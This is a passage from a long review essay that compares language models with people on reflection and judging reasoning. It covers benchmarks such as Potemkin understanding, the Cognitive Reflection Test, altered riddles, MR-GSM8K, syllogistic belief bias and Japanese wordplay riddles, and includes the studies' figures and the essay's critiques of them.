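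The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. Someone who says yes or no at random gets half the questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean guessing. They left the other two rates as they were. (The conference text of Mancoridis and colleagues gives the average for classifying as 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

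GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

Such contradictions could mean that a model has a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, or that it has no stable idea at all. To test this, the researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether what it had written was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o but about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 tied for the most editing errors of the seven models, though it made the fewest classifying errors.

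The researchers also tried a method that needs no human marking. A model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. In one case a model correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding too, since a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer.

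The most serious criticism is that the study has no human baseline. One critic objected that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people, and the experiment has nothing to compare the models' 40% with. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes they show, but this is their own impression from examples. In their conference text, they also ask for more than a definition from people, crediting someone with understanding haikus if they can define one "and provide a few examples".

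A stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, helped only modestly. But a concept counted as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do that in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Some of the questions are also harder, or the marking less reliable, than the average scores show. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* page shows one by a woman whose husband wouldn't eat a cake she had baked. Models had to write one line of dialogue making it obvious that the IKEA effect (valuing something more because you made it) was absent. Every model failed, and plenty of people who can define the effect might fail too. Another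 task was to make a two-player game symmetric. Gemini 2.0 gave both players the same payoff in every outcome, which looks correct, but the marker judged the answer wrong. The page shows only part of the answer, so the mistake may be in the rest.

For the seven models studied, a correct definition of a concept was poor evidence that the model could use it. The study doesn't show that people are very different.

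Nobody appears to have rerun this benchmark on models released in 2026. The closest thing to a retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which checked whether ten models agreed with their own examples in 3,951 cases covering 491 concepts. Consistency depended on both the model and the type of test, and Gemini 2.5 still contradicted itself in some cases. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, on questions about contracts, which often give ordinary words a special meaning. Adding the contract's own definition corrected more answers than it made wrong, but about half of the model's original errors remained. Some of those errors may have been unrelated to the definition, but a recent model can evidently be given the right definition and still answer incorrectly.

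### Do models fail where people fail?

The fourth premise is partly right. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The strongest models earned medal-level scores. The rules and explanations that contestants found hard were often hard for models too (the rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation). But the jurors noticed that models missed broad patterns that contestants sometimes found.

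Models can also do worse than people on questions that people find easy. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) asked people and models to predict what a character in a story would do when the character didn't know something important. People with no training got 92% right, 23 percentage points more than the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds reason to doubt that theory-of-mind tests valid for people are also valid for models.

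A model's unusual errors can still follow a pattern. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) had models write stories using invented grammar rules, one of which involved the ending "qw". Some models applied the ending too widely and wrote "togetherqw", much as children overextend grammatical rules. The third premise requires only that failures be few and predictable, whether or not they resemble human ones. If models misunderstand things in regular ways, researchers could write keystone questions aimed at those mistakes.

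### Can a description become a skill?

If a model learned to check its answers by reading about checking, the skill could still be real, because people also learn skills from descriptions. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) describes the view from cognitive science that people acquire procedural knowledge by compiling declarative knowledge into procedures. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player, who may first learn the proper technique for a serve as a set of facts and then learn to time it through practice.

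The tennis example also supports the sceptic a little, because the player had to practise. The closest thing a model has to practice is reinforcement learning, which usually trains it to solve problems but not to judge its own answers.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. A boy knows how to play chess if he can make legal moves, even if he can't state the rules, but being able to recite the rules isn't enough. Ryle also argued that the opposite view leads to an infinite regress. If acting intelligently required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on.

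Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, you know how to ride a bicycle if you know that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, and you grasp that fact in a practical way. Reading it in a manual may therefore not be enough. They also say that a ski instructor can know how to do a stunt that she can't perform herself.

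This dispute matters less here than one might expect, because both sides can accept reliable success in new cases as strong evidence of know-how, and neither has to accept a fluent description as proof of it. They disagree about what kind of knowledge someone who succeeds has. The ski instructor example shows that "knows how" can apply to someone who can't perform, but comparisons between models and people are about performance.

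A model that has been given a rule may still not apply it reliably. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for deciding whether every number in a list is positive: assume that they all are, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A person who understood the rule well might also lose their place when doing this in their head. So the collapse is good evidence that the model applied the rule unreliably, but weaker evidence that it didn't understand the rule.

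Some models resemble the boy who can play chess but can't state the rules. At the Linguistics Olympiad, models often gave an example sentence when the graders wanted the rule. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the knowledge of language implicit in models' probabilities with their answers to direct questions. In the best-resourced languages, the implicit knowledge was better by 0.473 in a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but by only 0.070 in the version with 27 billion. Testing a model by asking it to explain itself can therefore underestimate its skill, especially if the model is small.

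### The claim that models have no metacognition at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go much further than the sceptical argument, claiming that language models "lack metacognition entirely". On their account, a model generates text by a random walk through a network of likely next words, and nothing inside it tracks uncertainty or error, so "I'm not sure" is just another likely phrase. They also argue that a model always has to produce an output, whereas people can withhold judgment.

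This is a fair description of how a model produces text, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A person typing could also be described as a source of characters, each with some probability given the ones before, and that description wouldn't show whether the person was checking their work. Whether a model checks its work depends on how it computes the probabilities. Claude tracks its position in a line to decide where to break it, so the computation can include keeping track of something. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also keeps track of likely errors. A model that has to produce an output can still withhold judgment, because it can output "I don't know".

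Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that a model's stated confidence need not reflect any internal signal. But they hold that their diagnosis would stand even if a model's outputs were accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. This rules out some of the main evidence psychologists use to measure metacognition in people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do point to human brain systems that detect conflict and error. The equivalent in a model would be an internal signal that predicts its mistakes, which researchers can look for.

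### Predictions that would settle the matter

The simplest way to check whether a model can reflect or has only read about reflection is to change the test questions. If the model relies on having seen a question before, its score should fall much further than people's when the question changes, so people need to take the altered version too. If the altered version of a famous question has a different answer and the model still gives the original one, it has probably recognised the question without reading it properly. Researchers have used this method with trick questions and with stories about characters who hold false beliefs.

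A model that has only the description should also be much better at stating a rule than at using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures this for reasoning about other minds:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

Explicit questions are about what someone believes, feels or intends, and applied questions are about, for example, what the person will do as a result. A gap near zero between a model's scores on the two types could mean that it is bad at both, so both scores matter. A large gap is hard to interpret without human scores, because applied questions also require other knowledge.

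Training can create a gap between knowing the description of a skill and having the skill, for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In *MalruleLib* (2026), models solved 65.7% of a set of mathematics problems but predicted only 40.5% of the wrong answers that a student with a particular misconception would give. They had trouble even when told what the misconception was. The paper suggests that models struggle to follow a wrong procedure on purpose because training favours correct answers so heavily.

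The difference between describing a skill and having it should also show when a model has to act. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a game in which competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies roughly 30% of the time but turned them into correct action in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it described the right strategy and took the right action equally often, 25.9% of the time. The paper concludes that the gap had closed, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, apparently because the right descriptions and the right actions often came in different cases. Researchers can test doubt the same way, by checking whether a model behaves differently after it reports low confidence.

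Finally, a model's training text may include descriptions of language models. A model might predict that it will miscount the letters in a word because many people have written about chatbots doing so. That knowledge is about models in general, so it should predict another model's mistakes just as well. A model with self-knowledge should predict its own mistakes better than a different model can when both have the same information about its past answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account implies that no model will have this advantage. If one does, descriptions in the pretraining text are an unlikely explanation, since that text was written before the model existed.

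## Resisting the tempting wrong answer

Frederick's three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) includes the bat-and-ball problem. People average about 1.2 correct answers, while good language models have been getting all three right for some time. This makes models look far better than the average person at resisting a tempting wrong answer, but the test may partly measure arithmetic, and the models may have learned the questions during training.

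### Reflection or arithmetic?

In the bat-and-ball problem, if the total is *T* and the difference is *D*, the ball costs (*T* − *D*)/2. The lure is *T* − *D*, which is always exactly double the right answer. The other two questions work like this:

- Five machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The lure is 100 minutes. The answer is 5, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes.
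- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. When did it cover half the lake? The lure is day 24. The answer is day 47, because the patch doubles on the last day.

The maths in the CRT is easy, but people who are good at maths do better on it, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether it is anything more than a maths test. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who thought it wasn't, joined Frederick and others in an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), they gave 4,407 people eight questions with lures and eight maths questions of similar difficulty without lures. For one question with a lure, people had to work out the price of a hammer, given that a drill and the hammer cost $330 together and the drill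 costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% gave the right answer, $15, and 67% said $30.

Scores on the CRT and the maths test were closely related, with a correlation of 0.75. But the CRT explained 20% less of the variation in scores on a separate numeracy test than the maths test did, and 38% more of the variation in scores on a set of trick questions that needed little or no maths. It also better predicted people's attitudes to risk and delay, and their beliefs about such things as the paranormal. This suggests that the CRT measures something besides mathematical ability.

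The researchers then told people which questions they had missed and let them try again. The average score on the eight lure questions rose from 2.7 to 3.9. The new scores predicted numeracy better than the first scores had, and performance on the other trick questions less well, as one would expect if the first scores partly measured whether people notice their own mistakes. Still, people corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors. People who avoid the lure unaided nearly always solve the problem, but those who have to be told about the mistake often can't fix it or don't try.

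So in people the CRT measures both reflection and arithmetic. It should be a purer test of reflection for recent models, which make few mistakes in arithmetic this simple. But to establish that the CRT measures reflection, Meyer and colleagues showed what else it predicts in people, and researchers would have to show that again for models.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The best-known comparison of people and models on these questions is *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), which was later extended to cover GPT-4 but is now mainly of historical interest. Hagendorff and his colleagues wrote 150 new questions, 50 modelled on each of the CRT's three. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. They gave the questions to a series of OpenAI models and to the Prolific sample mentioned earlier, 455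 people after exclusions, each of whom answered one question of each type.

| Who answered | Right | Took the lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest and oldest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because they didn't understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one of them with "a lot". As models improved, they began to make the same mistake as people, and the largest GPT-3 models made it more often than people did. The researchers ran all the models at temperature 0, which may partly explain the higher rate, since a low temperature amplifies errors that many writers share. The tendency suddenly weakened with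 ChatGPT and disappeared with GPT-4.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried questions with a false assumption hidden in them, such as where whales have their gills, when whales have no gills. These questions need general knowledge instead of maths and vary much more than the CRT questions, so a model can't learn one method for all of them. The pattern was similar. GPT-3 caught the false assumption 18% of the time, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and GPT-4 88%, while 64% of people fell for it.

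Both ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason they avoided the lure. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. (They give its usual score as 96% in one experiment and 95% in another.) ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well without working as with it. Writing out the working did help GPT-3, although telling that model to use algebra mostly replaced the lure with other mistakes.

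Someone who answers "5 cents" at once, without writing anything down, may have a good feel for this kind of problem or may have seen it before. Either could be true of GPT-4. Hagendorff and colleagues prefer to call it well-developed intuition, but their experiment with GPT-3 shows how easily a model can acquire it. They gave GPT-3 solved examples before asking it a new question of the same type. Two examples raised its accuracy on the widget questions from 2% to 92%, seven raised it on the lily pad questions from 12% to 92%, and 30 raised it on the bat-and-ball questions from 0% to 78%.

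The widget questions were quickest to learn because the model only has to repeat the number that appears most often. Similarly, a model could learn to subtract and halve whenever a question gives the total price of two things and the difference between their prices. Replacing the bat with a potato doesn't rule this out. I would not quite call that memorising the answer, and a person's intuition presumably also comes largely from practice.

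 The two readings come apart only on a question that looks like the familiar one and needs a different method.

### Does it help to have seen the test?

Psychologists have had the same worry about people. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, Haigh (2016) asked 142 online volunteers whether they had seen any of the test's three questions before. Just over half had, and they averaged 2.36 correct answers, compared with 1.48 for the rest. Haigh warned that the test might no longer be valid for people who knew it.

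Yet Meyer and colleagues found that repeat test-takers gained almost nothing from each exposure. Among participants who were on record as having seen all three questions before, those who said they had seen none of them scored 1.10, and those who said they had seen all three scored 1.97. People who are good at the test are more likely to remember it, so measuring exposure by asking people whether they have seen the test makes its effect look much larger than it is.

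Most people who saw the questions again repeated their mistakes, missing 90% of the problems they had missed the time before. The few who improved were those who kept spending time on the questions. Their improvement carried over to a modified version with different answers, so they had learned a method.

This offers limited reassurance about models because survey participants usually see the questions without the answers, whereas a model's training text contains the answers and explanations of why people get them wrong. The closest human equivalent is the 34 people in Haigh's sample who believed they had seen a correct answer. They scored 2.59, compared with 2.13 for those who had seen only the questions, though this comparison also relies on memory.

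Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested models for this kind of familiarity by changing names and numbers in the CRT and two other well-known tests of bias. The lily pads, for example, covered the lake in 24 days instead of 48. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, and DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. Of the other six models, two stayed the same, three dropped slightly and one improved.

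The scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so there were probably 17 questions, and DeepSeek's drop is a single question. The eight models got 55 of 136 answers right on the originals and 53 on the altered versions. This is good evidence that they weren't reciting stored answers. But the same method solves the 24-day and 48-day versions, so a model that had memorised it would also get both right. Zhou and colleagues pooled the three tests, so the effect on the CRT alone is unknown. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o and the five other recent models all scored 100% on the unaltered CRT, while people in earlier research scored 21%.

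### Taking the trick out

Every question on the CRT has a trick, so a model that treated every question as a trick question would do well. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) tested for this by removing the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

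Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people from Princeton's participant pool did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the real ones. The models' mistakes on altered riddles nearly always came from finding a clever solution when the problem didn't need one.

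Memorisation seems to be part of the explanation. When given the first 40% of each riddle, some models could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if the models were recognising the riddle and giving its usual kind of answer.

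We shouldn't make too much of this, for two reasons. First, the models answered once, with extended reasoning switched off and a one-sentence explanation, while the people had pen, paper and no time limit. Second, the overall scores were almost equal, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people. People also have a bad habit, taking riddles literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, averaged 91% across both kinds of riddle, so even without extended reasoning a model can do much better than these people at telling whether a riddle has a trick.

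Writing a trick question is harder than answering one, because the writer has to work out which wrong answer will tempt people. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions. Only 22 of 128 were valid, meaning they had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, were clear and simple enough, and weren't copies of known questions. After the models considered what went wrong and tried again, the share of valid questions rose from 17% to 28%, and the new failures were mostly of the same kind as the old ones.

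The marking was strict because any one of three language model judges could reject a question. The judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human markers. No people tried the task, and most would surely find it difficult. But the models being tested could easily have explained what a CRT question is, so this is another case of models describing a skill better than they perform it.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

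*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, testing models on 544 questions that are meant to be easy. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Some involve counting objects in a picture or reading a neon sign, and others involve following simple instructions or noticing a false premise. The test includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it should make models look worse than they would on easy questions in general, although nearly all the models tested were newer than those used to select the questions.

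On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Human raters working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on the full set. The human score is inflated because the researchers had discarded any question that fewer than three of its four raters solved. With those questions included, the raters got 80.3% right.

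The models did less well when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated the chance that four attempts picked at random would all be correct. For a question with *c* correct attempts out of six, this is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. They then multiplied the results for the four questions in a family. This is a severe standard. If a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family right, its score for that family is not 96% but 33%, because C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15. The five best models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

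The 86% figure is higher than we would expect from the single-try scores. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 attempts in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models do better because their errors are concentrated in a few questions that they tend to get wrong repeatedly.

The human raters weren't asked to answer repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. If people's errors were random, an accuracy of 90.8% would give them 16 right answers in a row only 21% of the time. If a person who solved one question in a family always solved the other three, the figure would be 90.8%. The true figure is probably between the two. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people the same reasoning questions twice and found that those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong the second time.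 This suggests that people's errors aren't random either, but it isn't enough to assume that people are more consistent than the best models.

Models and people have difficulty with different types of question. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models made few mistakes. Across 19 question types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

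By comparison, only about 8% of wrong answers came from a model solving the well-known version of a question instead of the one asked, or accepting a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all attempts by the 18 models, though the rate must be higher on questions that contained such a trap. A language model assigned the causes, so these percentages are approximate. People fell into the same kind of trap. One question concerned a made-up event, and three of its four raters answered with the name of a real treaty.

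The general claim that language models fail simple altered puzzles is therefore out of date for the best models. They still fail some of these puzzles, and how often depends heavily on how much reasoning they do first. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score on arithmetic and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual questions fell by only about 3 points. The models that did so badly on the altered riddles were answering without extended reasoning, and might have done much better with it. The part of the older claim that still holds is that a model can solve three versions of an easy question every time and get the fourth wrong. Among the 12 best models, most of the question families with any failure fit this pattern.

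## Judging whether a piece of reasoning is sound

Given a question and someone's worked solution, a marker has to say whether the solution is correct, where it first goes wrong, and why. Suppose tickets cost $8, children pay half price, and a student works out what two adults and three children pay:

1. Two adults pay 2 × $8 = $16.
2. One child pays $4.
3. Three children pay $4 + $3 = $7.
4. Together they pay $16 + $7 = $23.

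The right answer is $28. The first error is in step 3, where the student added 3 instead of multiplying by it. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct but uses the wrong number from step 3, so a marker who objected only to step 4 would have missed the mistake. A right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

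### Marking school mathematics

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, tested language models on marking solutions to mathematics problems, a task they described as "reasoning about reasoning". They started from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They left some questions unchanged, rewrote some to ask for a solution in computer code, and reversed others to give the answer and ask for one of the original numbers. A small mathematics model wrote the solutions at temperature 1, which produced many subtle mistakes. Two trained annotators marked each solution, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. Solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning also counted as flawed. The test has 2,999 solutions, of which 1,571 are flawed.

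The score, out of 100, combines three things:

MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × (share of flawed solutions in which the model located the first error) + *w*₃ × (share in which it also explained the error correctly).

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the model separates correct solutions from flawed ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

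Here TP is the number of correct solutions the model accepted, TN the flawed ones it rejected, FP the flawed ones it accepted and FN the correct ones it rejected. Perfect marking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to spread out the models' scores, and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 comes to about 50.5.

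| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located | Located and explained | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 38.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2% | 98.3% | 29.1% | 15.0% | 17.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2 |

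Good models of that time solved more than 80% of GSM8K problems, but the best of them located the first error in fewer than half of the flawed solutions. GPT-4-Turbo had trouble finding errors, but it could nearly always explain the ones it found. It also rejected 30% of the correct solutions.

The formula favors models that reject solutions too readily, because two of its three parts count only flawed solutions. Llama 3 8B rejected almost every solution, including 97% of the correct ones, and still scored 17.2.

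Some models' verdicts also depended on factors unrelated to the solution being judged. When Zeng and colleagues showed each model three marked examples before asking for a verdict, two correct and one flawed, most models became more lenient. Claude 3 Sonnet's acceptance rate for correct solutions rose from 35% to 88%, but its rejection rate for flawed ones fell from 90% to 45%. Changing the mix of examples shifted the verdicts in the same way.

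Zeng and colleagues are only partly right to argue that their test resists contamination because knowing the answer to a question isn't enough to mark someone else's attempt at it. A model that has memorized the answer can reject any solution that ends with a different number without reading the steps, though it does have to read them to locate the first error. Their main evidence is that models trained heavily on GSM8K-style problems, such as WizardMath, did terribly. But those models mostly ignored the instructions and solved the problem again, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have spotted the errors. The test has also been public since 2023, and later models may have trained on the marked solutions.

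These scores are now dated, and reasoning models soon did much better on similar tests. *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested whether models could find the earliest error in solutions to problems from school exercises to olympiad questions. On a score that balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, GPT-4o got about 62 out of 100 and the reasoning model o1-mini got about 88.

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, had models judge every step of 100 solutions from the MR-GSM8K test. The open model Qwen3-32B judged about 93% of steps correctly when it saw only the steps up to the one it was judging, and about 73% when it saw the whole solution, which is the more usual method. The 93% overstates the model's ability because most steps are correct even in flawed solutions, so a marker who approved everything would also do well. On macro-F1, which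 gives the rare wrong steps as much weight as the right ones, the same model scored 0.79 out of 1.

Do and colleagues also found that solutions reached the right answer 52% of the time when every step was relevant and followed from the ones before, and 24% of the time otherwise. A marker who checked only the final number would therefore pass about a quarter of the flawed solutions.

*Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models of late 2026 make few mistakes in simple logic and arithmetic, so they should catch most slips in school mathematics. I expect them to mark it better than most adults, but the humans in these three studies wrote the answer key, and none of the studies gave the task to ordinary people.

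### Planning is a different skill

*Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same vocabulary but seems to show the opposite pattern, with models strong at planning a solution (the meta-level) and weak at carrying it out (the object-level). Its FRANKLIN dataset contains questions like which country in Eastern Europe had the highest energy consumption in 2019. The plan is to list the countries, look up each one's figure and compare them. Carrying it out requires the actual figures.

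One study tested four small models from 2024 and recruited people on Prolific to rate the responses. When the models had to plan first, the raters found a rational approach in 83% to 95% of the responses to FRANKLIN questions. But when the models had to answer directly, 53% to 88% of their responses contained no attempt at an answer. When they did attempt one, they sometimes invented data or made arithmetic errors. One response multiplied 12,600,000 by 0.998 and got 12,492,000 instead of 12,574,800.

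So these models could describe how to solve a problem much more reliably than they could solve it, as the sceptical argument would lead us to expect. But this doesn't show that they could have judged someone else's plan. A missing answer also isn't always a failure of reasoning. Some of the questions are about a country's urban population in 2027, and a model with no data to look up might be right to decline.

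### How people judge arguments

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias and usually study it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, although the first premise and the conclusion are false. "All cats drink water, tigers drink water, so tigers are cats" is invalid, although every statement in it is true. (The same reasoning would make horses cats.)

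In the classic study, *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. These are the percentages they accepted:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, people were 32 percentage points more likely to accept an argument if it was valid, and 47 points more likely if its conclusion was believable. With the four kinds of argument weighted equally, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the errors were on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones.

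Language models learn from text written by people, who tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, and some models have the same bias. *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and several models on the same problems, including syllogisms. Both were more accurate when the content supported the logic. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and Google's PaLM 2 models decide which conclusions follow from a pair of premises. The larger models were more logical than both the smaller ones and people, but even the largest made some of the same systematic mistakes as people.

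Those models are old, and syllogisms are easy for newer ones. Logic textbooks list every valid form, so a model that replaces "penguins" and "birds" with letters can look the argument up or work it out. For syllogisms, knowing the description of the skill is nearly enough to have it. Good performance on bare syllogisms therefore wouldn't show that a model can resist an appealing conclusion in a newspaper column, where the premises are half hidden and no textbook lists the form.

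People are also stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from someone else. One of these arguments was actually their own, and the researchers had misled them about which answer they had originally given. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier.

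The participants may have been strict partly out of loyalty to the answer they thought they had given. But they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, so they also reasoned better when judging the arguments than when writing them. In Tsui's experiment with planted errors, models similarly corrected mistakes in a user's message far more often than the same mistakes in their own replies. To compare fairly how well people and models judge reasoning, researchers would need to tell both the same thing about who wrote it.

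### Finding the right answer and throwing it away

A solver also has to judge reasoning midway through a problem, when deciding whether to keep a possible answer. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* using *nazonazo*, wordplay riddles that Japanese children grow up with.

One famous Japanese riddle, too well known to be a useful test, goes roughly, "It's *pan*, but you can't eat it. What is it?" The solver has to treat *pan*, the Japanese word for bread, as a sound and look for other words that contain it, instead of taking the obvious approach of thinking of stale or mouldy bread. *Furaipan*, a frying pan, fits. The answer is easy to check because the word ends in *pan* and nobody can eat a frying pan. Other riddles depend on reading numbers as words or taking written characters apart.

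Mizumoto and colleagues collected 201 riddles and used 120 of them to compare models with people. The 126 human participants each answered 20 riddles under a time limit and averaged 52.9% correct. The 19 reasoning models averaged 17.6%, and the 16 other models averaged 7.6%.

The gap was less permanent than these averages suggest. They cover models released between 2023 and 2025, and the newest and best of these, GPT-5, scored within the margin of error of the human average (46.6% to 59.2%). Models have improved a great deal since then. The human average is also an odd basis for comparison, because it was unusual to score near 53%. People's scores clustered at the extremes, with peaks at 0 and 20 out of 20.

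A low score on these riddles needn't mean poor judgment, either. Language models process text in chunks that don't neatly match sounds or the parts of a Japanese character, so they may never have thought of the right answer. To distinguish this problem from poor judgment, Mizumoto and colleagues searched the written reasoning of four models for cases where the right answer appeared but the model gave a different one.

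| Model | Answered | Right | Wrong, but the right answer appeared in the reasoning | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 194 | 72 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 199 | 42 | 48 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 201 | 61 | 35 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 201 | 29 | 9 | 5% |

If Grok 4 had kept every right answer that appeared in its reasoning, it would have solved 120 of 194 riddles, or 62%, instead of 37%. Claude Opus 4 would have gone from 30% to 48%. Failing to recognise right answers was a large part of the problem for both models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, its reasoning rarely contained the right answer.

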